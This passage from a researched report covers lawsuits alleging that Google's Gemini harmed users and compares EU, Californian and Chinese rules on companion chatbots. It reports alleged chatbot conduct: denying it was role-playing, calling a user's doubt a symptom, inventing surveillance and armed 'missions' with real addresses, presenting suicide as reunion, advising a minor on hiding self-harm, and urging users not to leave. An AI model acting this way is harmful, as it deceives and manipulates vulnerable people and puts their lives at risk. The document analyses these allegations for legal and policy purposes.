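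He then tried Gemini Live, the voice mode, and told it, "You're way too real." He also subscribed to Google AI Ultra, a paid tier, and soon switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

The complaint alleges that Gemini's tone changed once the Florida man was using Gemini Live. It allegedly talked as if it were influencing real events, adopted a persona he had not requested, and called him its husband and king, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). He called it Xia and, according to the lawsuit, came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

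In September, Gemini allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that he could not trust his father. It also allegedly sent him on missions to get it a robot body. On 29 September he went to a storage facility near the airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. According to the complaint, Gemini had told him to leave no witnesses. After more failed missions, it allegedly presented death as a way for them to be together, and kept doing so when he said he was afraid.

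### The design claims and Google's reply

According to the complaint, Gemini's behaviour was the expected result of how Google built it and "was not a malfunction". The family objects to four aspects of the design.

Jargon reports that the model Gavalas upgraded to had affective dialog, Google's feature for sensing and responding to emotion in a user's voice. It is unclear whether he used it, because developers had to turn it on and the more expressive Gemini Live apparently reached consumers' phones only in November, a month after he died. He may have been talking to an older system that sounded human but could not detect his tone. In that case, the family could still object to the realistic voice, but not to emotion-sensing.

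The family also alleges that Google failed to act on 38 "sensitive query" flags produced by Gavalas's messages about self-harm and violence, and did not restrict his account. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* puts the period covered by the complaint at seven weeks, which would be more than five flags a week. A single flag could come from someone writing a crime novel, but a steady run of them from one account is harder to dismiss. Google may have missed that pattern if it only checked messages one at a time instead of counting flags by account.

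The complaint also says that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which seems to conflict with the 38 flags. The phrase may mean that software flagged the messages but nothing further happened. The complaint says that no human intervened, while the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's reviewers.

The broadest claim is that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". According to Jargon, Google has said that people have longer conversations by voice. This shows that Google measured conversation length, but not that it trained Gemini to increase it or chose the voice for that reason. The business motive is also less direct than the claim suggests, because a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs Google more by talking for longer, though one who feels attached may be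 more likely to renew. Google's reward signals and its criteria for launching the voice would be much better evidence.

The lawsuit also claims that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". In August, Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". If the quotation is accurate and complete, Gemini gave a false answer to a crucial question and treated his doubt as a symptom.

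Google replies that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. It says Gemini clarified that it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times, and that its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect. The transcripts partly support this. Jargon found several occasions when Gemini told Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation. In their final conversation, it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times. Gemini did break character, contrary to the literal wording of the complaint.

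But the scenario resumed after these reminders. Google's description is more convincing if Gavalas asked to continue each time than if Gemini returned to the story unprompted, because in that case the reminders only paused it. Gavalas had also apparently stopped treating the story as fiction by the time he drove to the airport. Gemini had given him real addresses, and Edelson argues that finding real buildings there strengthened his belief.

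### Whether the voice made a difference

The main reason to suspect the voice is the alleged change in tone after Gavalas started using Gemini Live, but several other things were happening at about the same time.

| Possible cause | Why it is plausible | Records that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | Gemini's tone allegedly changed after he moved to Gemini Live | Which messages he spoke, and the voice system and settings he had |
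| New model | He switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro within the same few weeks | The time of the switch, and both models' replies to the same messages |
| Automatic memory | Google introduced it in August 2025 | His memory settings, and what Gemini received from earlier chats |
| Divorce and criminal case | Both began before he used Gemini | Medical records, and messages to family and friends from before August |
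| Very long conversations | Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on | The length of each conversation, and where Gemini first endorsed a delusion |

Published accounts differ on the order of events. Bloomberg Government links the new persona to Gemini Live, while AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* links it to the model upgrade. The wiki also says the chatbot began calling itself Xia, but Jargon reports that Gavalas chose the name. Joel Gavalas found the chat logs on his son's computer. They run to 2,000 printed pages, and their timestamps could settle both questions.

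Memory is a particularly strong alternative to voice as an explanation. Without it, the user has to reintroduce the story in each new conversation. With persistent memory, the software carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that it supplies a note that the user is married to Xia, an AI held captive near Miami. The model may then treat the marriage as fact, and starting a new chat no longer gives it a chance to recover. If the logs show Gemini greeting him in the persona of Xia before he had mentioned her, memory was probably responsible.

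Chow quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation, who calls the August change to Gemini's memory a potential factor. Bogen adds that guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer. The complaint cites persistent memory and the model upgrade alongside voice, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues Google, Alleging Gemini Coached Son’s Suicide*. Evidence that memory caused the harm would therefore weaken the case against the voice mode, but it wouldn't necessarily help Google, which designed both.

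Gavalas was also under considerable strain. Police had arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, and he pleaded not guilty. In September prosecutors agreed to drop the case if he met certain conditions, Chow reports. On 19 September police cited him for driving with an expired licence, which violated the agreement and led to an order to appear in court. He drove to the airport ten days later. He also suddenly quit his job in late September, though the delusion could have caused this.

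His father said he had no known mental health problems, and Jargon reports no documented history of any, but an illness could have begun that summer. Strain may also have made him more susceptible to a chatbot that offered love and an enemy to blame. American injury law usually requires a defect to be a substantial cause of the harm, not the only one, so the family would not have to show that the divorce played no part.

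The effect of conversation length is harder to separate from that of voice, because voice may have made the conversations longer. If speaking made it easy to continue for hours, and Gemini's safeguards failed only in the later hours, then voice contributed even if its sound had no other effect. Holding length constant would hide that contribution, as it could in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

Researchers could resend Gavalas's logged messages to Gemini, varying whether they arrived as speech or text, whether memory was on, and which of two models answered. Counting the replies that endorsed a delusion in each of the eight versions would show how much each factor changed Gemini's behaviour. The researchers would need his original audio to test whether his tone mattered. They would also need the old models, and Google is about to discontinue the one that offers affective dialog. After that, Google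 could still run the tests if it has kept a working copy.

Replays would not show how the voice affected Gavalas. A false claim may be more believable when spoken in a tender voice than when read on a screen. Jargon cites researchers in Germany and Denmark who hypothesise that moving from text to voice may further blur the boundary between humans and chatbots. Gavalas's remark that Gemini was too real shows that the voice impressed him, but does not show that it made him believe the later claims. Comparing his state of mind after spoken and typed sessions would not isolate the voice's effect either, because he may have chosen to speak when he was most upset.

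Google may have better evidence in its records of other users. If it gave the new voice to a random group before releasing it to everyone, it could compare how many people with and without it went on to produce repeated sensitive-query flags. A difference would be evidence of the voice's effect on users in general, but could not prove what happened to one man.

### Can emotional design be a product defect?

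Product liability law developed for physical goods such as cars and ladders. A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when built exactly as planned. Courts commonly ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits given the safer designs available. For Gemini, a safer design might use a more neutral voice in emotional conversations, or suspend a story after repeated signs of self-harm.

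The main precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let claims including wrongful death proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death.

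Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's speech, according to FOX 13 News' *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*.

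Google's defence in *Gavalas* relies on the same distinction. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims refer to design but are really about what the chatbot wrote and said, according to *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026). It also argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). In its July reply, Google said that deciding when Gemini should refuse to respond is an editorial judgement, and that the First Amendment also protects people's use of expressive tools, according to *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (MLex, 2026).

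The voice fits Conway's idea of a defect best, because Google could change how Gemini sounds without changing what it says. But what allegedly led to Gavalas's death was mostly what Gemini said about the agents, the missions and the promise of a life together. The claim about the voice, the family's strongest in law, may therefore be the hardest to connect to his death. The other claims are mixed. Google could suspend an account after repeated flags without judging any particular idea, but a failure to admit to role-play is both a design problem and something Gemini said.

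Plaintiffs have also used this approach against social media companies. According to Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, plaintiffs in hundreds of cases consolidated in the same federal district challenged features that allegedly foster compulsive use and did not base their core claims on what other people posted. In a chatbot, the company's own model produces the words, so it is harder to separate features from content and harder for the company to blame someone else for what the chatbot says.

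*Garcia* is a limited precedent. A ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida does not bind a federal judge in California, and Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with the family early in 2026, as Jones (2026) notes in *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*. The court in *Gavalas* appears not to have ruled on Google's motion by early December 2026.

Google has since said that it trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact", according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Under American evidence rules, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

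A second family sued Google over Gemini's design in November 2026. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, alleges that a 13-year-old girl came to exchange thousands of messages a month with Gemini through Google search on a school laptop, and that Gemini helped her plan her suicide. The summary does not mention voice. If the allegations are true and she typed her messages, a user can form a dangerous bond with Gemini without hearing it speak.

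## Laws on companion chatbots and emotion recognition

Rules that apply to companion chatbots took effect in the European Union, California and China in 2026. The EU mainly regulates software that infers people's emotions from their voices, faces or bodies. California regulates how chatbots respond to suicidal users and how they treat children. Of the three, only China directly regulates emotional dependence on chatbots and efforts to stop users from leaving.

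### The European Union: limits on reading emotions

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 3 defines biometric data broadly, as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which appears to include measurements of the pitch and pace of a user's voice. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, lists sadness among the emotions covered but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A chatbot that detects only that a user sounds tired would therefore fall outside the definition. But companies can't avoid the definition just by renaming an emotion. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, under draft EU guidelines, detecting an "angry attitude" counts as detecting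 anger.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the European Commission does not regard inferring emotions from written text as using biometric data. The legal position of a voice chatbot may therefore depend on a difference in design that the user might not notice. A chain of three models that infers sadness from a transcript is probably outside the definition, while a direct speech model that infers it from the user's tone is probably inside.

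The word "purpose" in the definition also creates uncertainty. A product built around Google's affective dialog would fit the definition, because Google advertised the feature as detecting emotion. If GPT-Live responds to users' moods, OpenAI could argue that this is a by-product of processing sound rather than the system's purpose.

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm CMS gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger. Emotion recognition is generally legal elsewhere, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so a companion chatbot may detect the mood of someone talking to it at home.

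Since 2 August 2026, however, companies that use such a system have had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a pop-up that appears before a computer game starts and tells players the game is recording their faces and capturing their emotions. Under the Act, companies need not explain in the notice why they want this information, though EU data protection law requires them to disclose the reason separately.

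The Act also classes every emotion recognition system that it doesn't ban as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. The accuracy declaration would be useful because emotion recognition is often wrong. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so in 2026 a company could release a companion chatbot that recognises emotions and avoid the requirements as long as it made only minor changes.

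Chatbot providers must also tell users that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission interprets that exception narrowly and treats a human-sounding voice as a reason to doubt that it applies. It considers one notice enough for most chatbots but expects companion chatbots to need periodic reminders, because users may become attached or dependent. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks.

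These notices address the belief that a chatbot is a person. They do little about the belief that it is conscious, since someone can know that they are talking to AI and still believe that it loves them. The belief that a chatbot is conscious was the most common theme in the accounts collected by the Human Line Project.

### The EU's bans on manipulation

Two other bans have applied since 2 February 2025, whether or not a system reads emotions. The first covers techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A technique is banned only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation,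 if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The law firm Stevens & Bolton gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm requirement probably excludes most manipulative farewells, because a reply that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds hardly causes significant harm. A stronger case would involve months of such replies to someone who was losing sleep or spending money they couldn't afford. According to the news site ThePrint, the Commission's examples of banned practices include AI-enabled dark patterns that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

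Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. A long-term mental illness might count as a disability, and children count as vulnerable because of their age. But the second ban would probably not cover a company that exploited a healthy adult's loneliness, unless a court treated isolation as a social situation.

### California: suicide, children and the right to sue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and video game characters that can discuss only the game. It also exempts stand-alone smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to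 provoke an emotional response.

Companies that offer companion chatbots in California have four main duties:

- They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human.
- They may let it talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details.
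- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user of this at least every three hours of continuing use, along with a suggestion to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

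Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. None of these duties stops a company from training a chatbot to prolong conversations or having it plead with an adult to stay.

The parents of Emma, a 13-year-old, filed *Emma v. Google* in a California state court on 4 November 2026. The suit includes claims under this law and for defective design, negligence and failure to warn. According to the EdTech Law Center, Emma never sought out a chatbot. Gemini allegedly appeared through Google's AI Mode in response to an ordinary search, and later advised her on hiding her self-harm from her family. No court has ruled on the allegations.

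One likely dispute is whether a chatbot inside a search engine counts as a companion. Google could argue that people use AI Mode to find information. The family could reply that the law depends on what a chatbot can do and exempts only bots used solely for the purposes it lists. The technology site Built In reads the definition as covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it might even cover banking bots that help customers manage stress.

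If the family relies on the duties specific to minors, they must also show that Google knew Emma was a minor. Her alleged use of a school laptop and account could help them prove this. Her heavy use allegedly began in December 2025, before the law took effect, so the claim presumably covers only what happened from January.

The minimum damages depend on how a court counts violations. If Google had no adequate protocol and the court counted that as one violation, the minimum would be $1,000. If the court instead counted, say, 200 harmful replies separately, it would be $200,000. Actual damages in a case this serious could exceed either figure.

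### China: rules on dependence and on leaving

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cite the Character.ai case, and a Chinese standards body had already named addiction to human-like AI as a risk in September 2025.

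*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, contains the full rules. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering, work and education tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

Several provisions address the practices that engagement optimisation can produce:

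- **Dependence.** Providers must not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Nor may providers make it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence.
- **Reminders.** Providers must remind all users about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, they must also display a prominent notice that the content comes from AI.
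- **Leaving.** Providers must offer an easy way to leave, such as a button, spoken command or keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.
- **Distress.** If providers discover that a user is having extreme mood swings, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as a suicide attempt, providers must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.
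- **Minors.** Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

The ban on excessive catering comes closest to outlawing sycophancy, but it appears to apply only if the flattery also causes dependence and damages relationships, which would be difficult to prove. The rule on goals is also weak, because a Chinese company that aims to retain users, as Chai does, could say that it wanted people to enjoy the app, not depend on it.

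Emma allegedly asked Gemini, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". If the Chinese rules had applied, her message could have triggered a notice about dependence. It is unclear whether they would cover a search chatbot like hers, because they exempt question-answering services unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. California does not require notices about dependence.

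### One voice companion under three laws

Suppose an adult has been talking to a voice companion at home for two and a half hours. At one in the morning, she says in a flat voice that she is fine but wants to stop. The software infers from her tone that she is sad, and the companion replies, "You sound so low. Please don't go yet."

| | EU AI Act | California's companion law | China's measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
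| Inferring sadness from her voice | Legal if the company tells her | No specific rule | Legal, and providers must identify users at risk |
| Urging her to stay | Banned only if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | No specific rule | Banned, because she has asked to leave |
| Reminders | That it is AI, probably repeated | That it is AI, if she could mistake it for a human | That it is AI, and a usage reminder after two hours |
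| If she says she is suicidal | No specific rule | Refer her to a crisis service | Intervene, and contact her emergency contact if her life is clearly at risk |

If her employer provided the companion, EU law would probably ban it from inferring her mood. If she were 15, China would ban the service from acting as her partner, and a Californian company that knew her age would have to send her a reminder every three hours.

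In China, a user's exact words could determine whether the rule on leaving a chatbot session applies. "Stop" is clearly a request to leave, but "I should really get some sleep" might be a hint, a complaint or an invitation to persuade the user to stay. People often say goodbye to chatbots indirectly, so providers will need to decide which phrases end the session. The rule doesn't cover a notification the next morning saying that the companion missed the user, though the ban on inducing dependence might.

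### Limiting emotion detection and requiring it

The EU restricts reading emotions from a voice because it considers the practice risky, while China expects companies to notice when users are in distress or becoming dependent. California requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and software can usually detect such thoughts from words alone.

A company can obey all three sets of rules, for example by telling European users that it reads their moods or by looking for distress only in their words. But the European and Chinese rules encourage opposite designs. In Europe, a company can avoid the high-risk requirements by ignoring users' tone, and its chatbot will miss distress that shows only there. In China, a company that fears punishment for missing a crisis has a reason to monitor users as closely as it can.

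The conflict is most serious in European schools, where the ban on emotion recognition could prevent a voice tutor from detecting desperation in a pupil's voice. The exception for medical and safety reasons might cover a system designed to prevent suicide, but probably not general monitoring of pupils' moods. Software could still check pupils' written messages for distress, because text is not biometric data. Emma allegedly told Gemini about her distress in plain words, so detecting it would not have required analysing her voice.

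Much of the conflict would disappear if the law regulated how companies use estimates of users' moods more closely than whether they make them. The EU requires companies to tell users that software is reading their emotions, but not whether the company will use this to help them or to keep them talking. China's approach is better in this respect because it requires companies to act on distress and forbids them to obstruct users who want to leave. It also bars companies from training models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent. If that category includes recordings that reveal a user's mental health, a company would need consent before using them to reward a model for making people sound happier.

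### Objections and enforcement

China's approach seriously compromises privacy. Providers must require users to supply their age and an emergency contact or guardian, and must take measures to identify minors. People who confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know may stop if the company might call their family. The rules require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, and to contact others only in clear emergencies or cases of serious financial loss, but companies still have to monitor intimate conversations to find these cases.

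California applies its rules on minors only when a company knows the user's age. This reduces the need for identity checks but also gives companies a reason to avoid learning how old their users are.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for loose definitions and for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard. They want the rules to consider users' mental state as well. This could help adults with psychosis or mania, whom age-based rules overlook, but companies would have to learn more about their users' health.

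Free speech is a stronger legal obstacle in the United States. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed an early version of California's bill, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. A rule against telling users "don't go" would restrict what a chatbot may express, and the judge in *Garcia* found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive its speech. A rule requiring sessions to end when the user asks would be easier to defend because it resembles a requirement for a working off switch.

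In China, the same legal article prohibits inducing dependence and bans content that endangers state security or contradicts "socialist core values". A company may therefore run a system that protects distressed users alongside one that censors their political conversations.

Rules on companion chatbots can also override adults' choices. China's December 2025 draft would have banned services from simulating an elderly user's relatives, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final measures drop that ban and instead require guidance and risk warnings for elderly users. A widow can therefore choose to talk to a simulation of her husband, though she may be unusually easy to exploit. Adults can also dismiss the two-hour reminder and carry on.

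This freedom limits what reminders can achieve. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people overlook notices they see too often. The example of ELIZA suggests that even a notice people read may not weaken their bond with a chatbot.

Fines can be far larger in the EU than in China. China's highest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A European fine of 7 per cent for a company with a turnover of €1 billion would be €70 million, more than 2,000 times as much. Chinese regulators can also order a service to shut down, and app stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

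In the EU, the Commission's AI Office now supervises chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as Gemini and ChatGPT. National authorities generally supervise companion apps built on another company's model. The AI Office can demand data, inspect offices and impose fines. It could use the data to find out things outsiders can't, such as whether a company rewarded its model for keeping sad users talking.

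California relies heavily on injured users to enforce its law by suing, and *Emma v. Google* will test whether that law covers general-purpose chatbots. The first annual reports, due from July 2027, will show how often companies referred users to crisis services in 2026, but not how long those users had been talking to the chatbot or whether it had encouraged them to continue.
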